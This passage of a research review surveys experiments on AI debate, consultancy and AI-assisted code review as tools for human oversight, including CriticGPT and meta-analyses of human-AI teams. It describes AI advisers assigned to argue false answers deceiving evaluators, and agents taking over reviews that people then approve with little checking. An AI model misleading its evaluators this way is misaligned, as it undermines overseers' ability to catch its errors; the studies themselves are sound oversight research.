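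Accuracy was 63 to 70% with the story alone, 72 to 74% with quotations, and 68 to 72% with quotations and arguments. The ranges come from different ways of choosing the wrong answer. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. About a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The argument writers had also worked separately, so neither responded to the other's claims.

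The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time they selected the best 16 of 32 evaluators, allowed up to five minutes per judgment and let evaluators decline to answer. With quotations alone, evaluators were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time and abstained on the rest. Adding arguments and counter-arguments left them right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but evaluators who read arguments were more often confidently wrong. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, evaluators abstained more, and the error rates were almost equal (13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them).

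In both experiments, the evaluators without arguments still saw the quotations that the two sides had selected. The results therefore show that the arguments added little to the quotations, but people may still benefit from having two opponents search a long text for them.

### Debate when the evaluator cannot read the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) again used QuALITY stories but did not let the evaluators read them. Evaluators saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, so they knew far less about the stories than the debaters did. Almost all evaluators began with close to 50% confidence in each of the two answers.

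The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the evaluator questions a single adviser told to argue for one of the two answers. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so an evaluator who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which a knowledgeable AI may be defending a falsehood and nobody contradicts it.

Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and evaluators. Evaluators were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The comparison was not fully controlled, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy about four months after the first debates and the participants changed over time. Six participants were also on the research team.

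Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the evaluator 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the evaluator had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate reduces this problem because the opponent has read the story and can quote the missing passage. After debates, the most common cause of a wrong verdict (46% of cases) was that the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence.

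Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and the consultant, and debate had no advantage. Evaluators were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and evaluators did better when the consultant was defending the wrong answer (87% correct) than the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear gain with AI debaters on the same kind of story. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another AI judged most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate set of questions, evaluators who saw no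 arguments scored 60%.

High confidence was also a more reliable sign of a correct judgment here than in the chat experiment of Bowman and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and evaluators were right on 94% of them. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 95–98%.

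### Why the debate results differ

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the five comparisons. For Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, it uses the second judgment under the weaker incentive to abstain.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Who argued | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Hired writers | 72–74 (quotations only) | 68–72 |
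| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Hired writers | 75 (quotations only) | 72 |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Skilled people | 74 (consultancy) | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | None | GPT-4 | 80 (consultancy) | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 78 (consultancy) | 88 |

Access to the story probably matters a lot. People who can search the text, guided by quotations, already answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly and can check claims themselves. Those who can't read it rely entirely on the debaters, so they have more to gain. The comparison condition also changes with access. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with honest quotations for both sides, whereas the later teams compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time, which was an easier condition to beat.

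Verified quotations give the evaluator something to rely on when the debaters disagree. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. In their test with an AI evaluator, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with arguments and quotations, and highest with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. Much of the benefit of debate may come from each side picking out evidence, and the arguments around that evidence may do little good or some harm.

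It is less clear whether longer exchanges help. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, evaluators could stop whenever they liked, and a quarter of their wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. Khan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of rounds. But a second round did not help in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, and letting evaluators question the debaters did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

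The debaters' skill helps explain why debate gave no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023 but did with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024. GPT-4 quoted an average of 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, human evaluators became less accurate after debates. Even with GPT-4-Turbo, in 67% of wrong verdicts the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. In consultancy, greater skill lowers evaluators' accuracy because a more persuasive adviser does more harm when wrong. Evaluators were 80% accurate with GPT-4 consultants and 74% accurate with human ones.

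Finally, the successful experiments used skilled evaluators. Michael and colleagues relied largely on experienced debaters, and the better half of their evaluators each scored at least 90% after human debates. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, chosen for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. But Parrish and colleagues also selected evaluators for their two-turn experiment and still found no gain, so skilled evaluators are not enough on their own. Because the experiments differ in several of these respects at once, they cannot show how much each one contributes.

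### People who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Unlike readers of an unfamiliar science fiction story, people may have a stake in whether such claims are true. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. They judged whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged it again. The AI systems had reference sources and cited them. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

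Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. The 15.2% improvement that Rahman and colleagues report for this group is the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. Debate raised the group's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, and most of the rest of the difference comes from the fall in accuracy with consultancy. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the two methods.

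Participants were also less likely to abandon a correct view in debates than in consultancies. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Consultants who contradicted a correct participant from either group changed that person's mind about half the time.

The largest recent study with human evaluators is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In it, 507 people each read one debate, so no one could learn from one debate to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters differed from the evaluators only in general knowledge and ability, with no private document to quote from, which is closer to the situation that sandwiching was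 meant to imitate.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be due to an unluckily low start. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the nine-point difference in final accuracy is about 1.2 standard errors, too small to establish that debate beats consultancy on this task. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

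Combining several people's verdicts worked better, as it had for Khan and colleagues. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Debate seems to help only when the debaters know more than the evaluator, but the size of that gap is not all that matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps AI evaluators only when the debaters are better than the evaluator at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that an intermediate gap may work best, because an evaluator who knows far too little can't follow the arguments. Their human evaluators, who presumably faced the largest gap, still improved, but their final accuracy was far below the 88% in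 Khan and colleagues' story experiment, where verified quotations could settle many disputes.

### Advisers that are usually right

Consultancy may make the alternative to debate look worse than it is, because the consultant is wrong half the time and an AI adviser in ordinary use is not. Figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, participants would have matched the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time, and they would have done better with a more reliable one. People might behave differently if they knew how reliable the adviser was, probably by trusting it more, even when it was wrong.

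Recchia and colleagues studied this more realistic situation in 2025, telling participants that the AI was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions after chatting with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't change their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Seeing both sides apparently helped people catch the AI's errors but also made them doubt some of its correct answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile when the goal is to find errors, but it isn't visible in overall accuracy alone.

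In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

None of the debate experiments with human evaluators described here compared debate with an adviser that chose its own answer, a baseline that Recchia and colleagues consider hard to beat reliably. It is unclear what the human evaluator adds when the AI is willing to answer honestly. In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story and answered for itself, while people who judged its debates were right 88% of the time. On the questions that Carro and colleagues used, five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% correctly before seeing any debate,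 while people answered 57.6% correctly after seeing one.

Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the AI's own answer, and the experiments imitate these by telling one side to argue for a false answer. Khan and colleagues caution that their models' training made them tend towards honesty, and that debate may not work with models that try to deceive.

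## From 2024: Reviewing code with an AI critic

In June 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a short program and comments on possible errors. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, mostly on programs in which contractors had planted bugs. Unlike OpenAI's 2022 experiment on critiques of summaries, this one also scored the critic on its own, which made it possible to measure what the person added.

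### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

The evaluators came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they turned down 4% of tasks. Assisted contractors received a review that CriticGPT had already filled in, typically with about four comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but they added new ones less often.

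Contractors graded the reviews, but never their own. They saw four reviews of the same program side by side, along with a description of the known bug, and didn't know who or what had written each review. On a scale from 1 to 7, they judged whether each review named that bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem.

In one published example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir", but it just checked whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also warned of possible vulnerabilities from opening files in read-only mode, which was harmless. A careful evaluator would keep the comment about the folder and delete the one about read-only mode.

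### What the contractors added

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than unassisted contractors did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were substantially more complete than those of unassisted contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT's reviews contained invented problems and nitpicks much more often than unassisted contractors' reviews did, and assisted reviews fell in between.

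The contractors therefore improved on CriticGPT mainly by removing false alarms, and they found few real bugs that it had missed. A critic can also raise fewer false alarms on its own by writing shorter reviews, but then it misses more bugs. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT at several review lengths and found that, on natural bugs, the human-AI teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone when their reviews were equally complete. This is a limited form of complementarity, and whether it is worth a contractor's pay depends on how much damage a false alarm does.

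McAleese and colleagues also read some of the unassisted reviews to see why the contractors had done worse than the models. They mostly blame the reviews for being too short, then gaps in knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then the difficulty of the bugs. If short reviews were the main cause, a firmer instruction to list every problem might have produced part of the gain without any AI, but the experiment didn't test this.

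### What the 60% figure means

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that a second contractor preferred the review written with CriticGPT's help to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time. If the reviews were equally good, the figure would be 50%. The announcement opens by saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which is easy to misread as a 60% improvement.

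Contractors preferred assisted reviews to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons on natural bugs, with ties counted as half. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 58.0 to 62.8%, or a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 65%. The preference is therefore real but modest, and it doesn't measure how many more bugs people found. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's unedited reviews to those of unassisted people, in 62.8% of comparisons. The difference between the two rates is well within the noise, so there is no sign that human editing made the reviews more appealing overall.

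Preference is also an imprecise measure of a review's quality. Contractors considered style and conciseness, and they often disagreed about which of two reviews was better. They agreed much more about whether a review had named the known bug.

### How the choice of bugs affected the comparison

OpenAI asked the contractors who planted bugs to test each one against a critic model and keep it only if the model missed it at least once in three attempts, but did not enforce this rule strictly. The rule favours people because it removes bugs that the model catches in all three attempts, but it is a weak filter. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance. OpenAI also updated the critic twice during the work, and contractors screened many of the bugs against ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, not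 the final version.

CriticGPT had an advantage on this test because it had trained on bugs that the same pool of contractors had planted in the same way. That training can't explain its whole lead over the contractors, since ordinary ChatGPT also beat them.

The natural bugs came from programs that a contractor had already given a low score, with a clear explanation of the problem. This selection also favours people, because it would rarely include a bug that people tend to overlook. McAleese and colleagues confirm that the natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. Results on this set therefore probably understate how much a critic helps with the natural bugs that people miss.

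Both sets contained only programs with known bugs, so the experiment measured false alarms within faulty programs but not how often an evaluator who starts from a list of complaints would reject a correct program. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make mistakes after reading about invented problems, but does not say how often.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", to look for flaws that people had missed. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

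The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures do not show that critiques made people four times as good at finding flaws. Suppose that CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, including the 6% that a second reader would have marked down anyway. That reader would then have marked down 24% of the selected answers without seeing a critique. A fair test would have had people reread the selected answers both with and without the critiques. Nor did anyone check the reported problems against an answer key, so some contractors may have accepted false ones. The result does suggest that a critic can help people decide which answers to recheck, even if reading the critique itself does little to help them.

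Critiques did not clearly help contractors choose between two programs. McAleese and colleagues showed them two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic improved their choices only slightly, within the noise. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems, because they had needed many attempts to get a correct solution but used only one critique per program. Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear gain when people chose between two summaries.

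### The experiment with 29 developers

A controlled experiment later in 2024 was less favourable to AI assistance. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers averaging 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small, complete Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example through duplication or misleading documentation, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

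The experiment compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

- In the manual condition, developers reviewed the program without AI help.
- In the GPT-4 condition, they started from a review that ChatGPT Plus had written in response to a one-sentence request.
- In the complete-review condition, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that an AI had produced it. This imitated a future tool that misses nothing.

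| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues named in the supplied review | none supplied | 42% (average) | 100% |
| Planted issues in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of all kinds reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review, average | none supplied | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
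| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6, so Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI added mainly low-severity issues. But the two raters agreed only weakly, and planted issues of "high" severity were often maintenance problems rather than dangerous bugs. GPT-4 missed some serious mistakes, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

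Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. The averages in the table give a lower figure, 81% (7.1 ÷ 8.8), perhaps because the researchers averaged the percentages of individual reviews. By either figure, developers accepted most of what GPT-4 had written. They also reported fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 when they started from GPT-4's review compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Their comments clustered on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to, whereas unassisted developers commented on more varied parts of the code.

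The assisted reviews took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even a complete and correct review saved no time, because developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code.

With so few reviews, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile gain. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the odds of finding a planted issue were almost exactly the same with GPT-4's review as without it, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. For an issue that half of unassisted developers find, that interval corresponds to a detection rate between 33% and 66% with assistance. Saunders and colleagues measured a gain of 18 percentage points for summaries, which is just outside this range, but their estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the two experiments do not clearly conflict.

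### Why the results differ

In both code experiments, people who started from an AI's review found about as many of the planted flaws as the review included, or slightly more. The benefit therefore depended on whether the AI found more flaws than the people it was helping. CriticGPT found many more than OpenAI's contractors, so contractors who adopted its comments improved a lot. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted flaws, fewer than experienced developers found on their own, so adopting them helped little. When Tufano and colleagues supplied a review that listed every planted flaw, detection rose to nearly 100%.

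Differences in the material probably widened the gap. OpenAI's contractors checked short pieces of code and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, while the 29 developers checked longer programs that the researchers had chosen because they required no special knowledge. CriticGPT also used a search procedure to select the best of 28 candidate critiques, whereas Tufano and colleagues used the first answer to a simple request.

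The developers might have done better by combining GPT-4's findings with a full search of their own. If they had found 50% of the issues themselves, and GPT-4 had independently found 42%, together they would have found 1 − 0.50 × 0.58, or 71%. The real figure would be lower, because some issues are hard for both people and GPT-4. Still, the actual result of 50% suggests that developers partly replaced their own search with GPT-4's list. Tufano and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing the AI's review only after the person has finished, which would prevent this but would not save time.

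*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviews of 179 proposed changes to open-source software with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments. It also raised many issues they had not mentioned, of which about 40% were meaningful. Reviewers who read both sets of comments would see more real issues, but would also have to reject more than half of ChatGPT's additions.

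### Experts and non-experts

The 29 developers had between 3 and 35 years of experience. Those with more experience were slightly more confident in their reviews but no more likely to find a planted issue. However, years of experience are a crude measure of skill, and the experiment was not designed to test whether experts and non-experts benefit differently from assistance.

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared experts with non-experts. Their AI rewrote a faulty program as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose, while trying to keep the program's behaviour the same. A person then had to find and repair the fault, which the AI did not point out. The 11 experts could solve hard programming-contest problems, and six had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts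 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

| | Programs repaired without help | With the program split up | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 33.3 | 59% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 | 111% |

Assisted non-experts did about as well as unassisted experts. They also worked faster, reaching a given standard of repair in 12 minutes instead of 40. Both groups repaired an extra third of the programs with assistance, so non-experts gained more only in relative terms. The benefit varied more clearly with difficulty than with expertise. Splitting up the program helped little on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes, but helped a lot on those that took them more than 40.

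The test used only 30 problems, and every program was faulty. Participants were told to debug the programs, so the experiment measured how well they could find and fix an error, not whether they would notice one in a program that looked correct. Wen and colleagues also did not test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and even their non-experts were fairly skilled.

People contributed more here than in the experiments with AI-written reviews. When GPT-4 tried to repair programs alone, splitting them up in the same way, the share of fully correct programs rose only from 18.3% to 21.7% on one collection of problems and from 6.3% to 12.5% on another. Those collections included programs that were correct from the start, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the table's, but GPT-4 clearly fixed few programs. It could make a program easier to understand without identifying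 what was wrong with it. This kind of assistance also doesn't give people a list of suspected errors that they might accept instead of searching for themselves.

Wen and colleagues asked people which of two ways of splitting up a program would better help them repair it. The participants' choices matched the later results 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, after seeing examples of earlier repairs, was right 78.1% of the time. This is a reason to distrust opinion surveys as evidence that a reviewing tool works.

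### Later experiments

Few of the studies from 2025 and 2026 counted errors against an answer key. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) did so for a task close to code review. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result, and developers can use it to test the program. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. One plausible but incorrect assertion was for a function that lists the elements two lists have in common. It failed when an element appeared twice in one list.

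Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. That is a flaw detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, giving a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. Yet they were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at roughly 4 out of 5.

Most participants saw an AI-written explanation of what each assertion checked. Overall, explanations did not improve judgement. Inaccurate explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The researchers chose the mix of accurate and inaccurate explanations, and older OpenAI models wrote them, so the experiment shows how inaccurate explanations can affect judgement and confidence, but not how often current tools produce them.

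In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people decided whether to accept nine small code changes. They saw GPT-4o's recommendation either alone, with review comments, or with both comments and detailed explanations. They followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw comments but no detailed explanations. Trust was highest with the detailed explanations, at 3.99 out of 5, and lowest with the recommendation alone, at 3.41. Neither measure shows whether people judged the changes correctly, and the study had no group without AI advice.

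*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a company's randomised trial in its own review system, which gives firmer evidence about review time. An AI proposed code changes in response to reviewers' comments, and reviewers who could see these proposals spent 5.5% longer looking at the code. A later trial showed the proposals to the code's author but collapsed them on the reviewer's screen, and review time did not increase. These results don't show whether the AI affected the number of bugs found, but the extra time fits the finding of Tufano and colleagues that people need time to check an AI's suggestions.

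### Evidence from real projects

Studies of AI review in companies and open-source projects are much larger, but they rarely measure how many bugs reviewers find. As *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) points out, they usually judge a tool by what developers did with its comments or by later changes to the code. The results vary widely:

- At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).
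- For a Google tool that checks code against written guidelines, the estimated share of comments resolved was near 40%.
- Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which covers September 2023 to September 2025.
- Across 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, significantly less than for human suggestions, in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

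These percentages measure different things, and they are not detection rates. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything, or adopt a suggestion that fixes a trivial problem or none at all. A tool with a low rate may still catch a few important bugs. To measure the effect on detection, researchers would have to check whether each comment identified a real bug and whether a person would have found it anyway.

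Speed is easier to measure, but the comparisons are hard to interpret. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that developers settled proposed changes in a median of 9 hours when they used GPT and 23 hours when they did not. The study did not assign the tool at random, so developers may have used it on easier changes. However, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that the Beko study of 4,335 proposed changes found longer average times after AI review.

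In the largest of these studies, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million proposed changes in 207 open-source projects. Reviews often went faster when an AI agent started them or when several agents took part, but review quality did not improve and appeared to decline. The researchers measured quality by warning signs in the process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions, and did not count bugs. Most of the apparent decline came from one sign, the use of the same reviewer for at least half of an author's changes, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and more than half of those involving AI. A project that sends every change to the same AI tool will show this sign automatically, so the decline is weak evidence that reviewers missed more bugs.

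The review discussions give more reason for concern. In 75 to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. Zhong and colleagues see the summaries as a useful starting point. But if people reply without examining the code, the result is close to the AI working alone.

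Developers' opinions are a separate kind of evidence. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 17 professional developers tried an AI tool for finding security holes in production code, and only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experts at the company commented on AI-written reviews of ten pieces of code, and their complaints included irrelevant or completely incorrect remarks. Such judgements can reveal false alarms, but not how many bugs the experts and the tool both missed.

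The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) is far larger, with 2,590 responses from a multinational software company. Developers there said that AI-assisted programming had increased the burden on reviewers, partly by producing more and larger changes. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. Developers with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to use AI review, which would hide some of its benefit, so the survey can't show whether the tools reduce reviewers' workload.

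## 2024 to 2025: Can an assisted person beat the AI working alone?

With CriticGPT's help, OpenAI's contractors caught about as many planted bugs as CriticGPT caught on its own. Research on other kinds of AI had often found that the person added little or made the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They included only experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so they could test for complementarity.

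### What 106 experiments found

The experiments scored performance on many scales. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People did better with AI than without it, by a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But on average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07).

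The second result changed sign under some conditions:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Combination against person alone | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

(When the person is better alone, both columns compare the combination with the person. The two figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models.)

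People therefore gained most from AI on tasks where the AI alone would have done even better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points that still left them less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI's advice. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

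In decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, a person working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. In creation tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain from combining the two there was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the loss on decisions. Accepting or rejecting an AI's answer is a decision, so most experiments on error detection involve the kind of task where the combination usually did worse. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

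The review contains little direct evidence about language models or finding errors. Its search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the AI systems into deep learning models, simpler models and systems that a person secretly operated. They did not count language models separately, and they later described most of the systems as non-generative. Only 96 of the 370 effect sizes involved text alone. The review also did not treat finding flaws in someone else's work as a separate kind of task.

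A newer analysis by the same team covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and select papers and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This second result clearly shows a disadvantage that had disappeared in the earlier review's studies from 2022 and 2023. The two sets of studies are almost entirely different.

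The second figure comes from just 54 experiments, because most researchers did not score the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The analysis also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality, and people checked only small samples of the agents' work. It is good evidence that complementarity remains uncommon with generative AI, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate for error detection.

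### A way to use people where they are better

In the 2024 review, only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one of them, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy to 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

A team at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to fact-checking. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues announced the project in December 2024, and Jain and colleagues reported the results in 2025. In their method, which they call hybridisation, the AI and the human evaluators judge items separately, and the researchers use the AI's verdict where it is confident and the human verdict where it isn't. The team then tested whether assistance could make people more accurate on the items where the AI wasn't confident.

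The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key. The researchers checked some of these verdicts themselves and found them very accurate. The evaluators came from the recruitment site Prolific and had no special training. If an evaluator said they could not judge a sentence confidently, the researchers counted that response as wrong.

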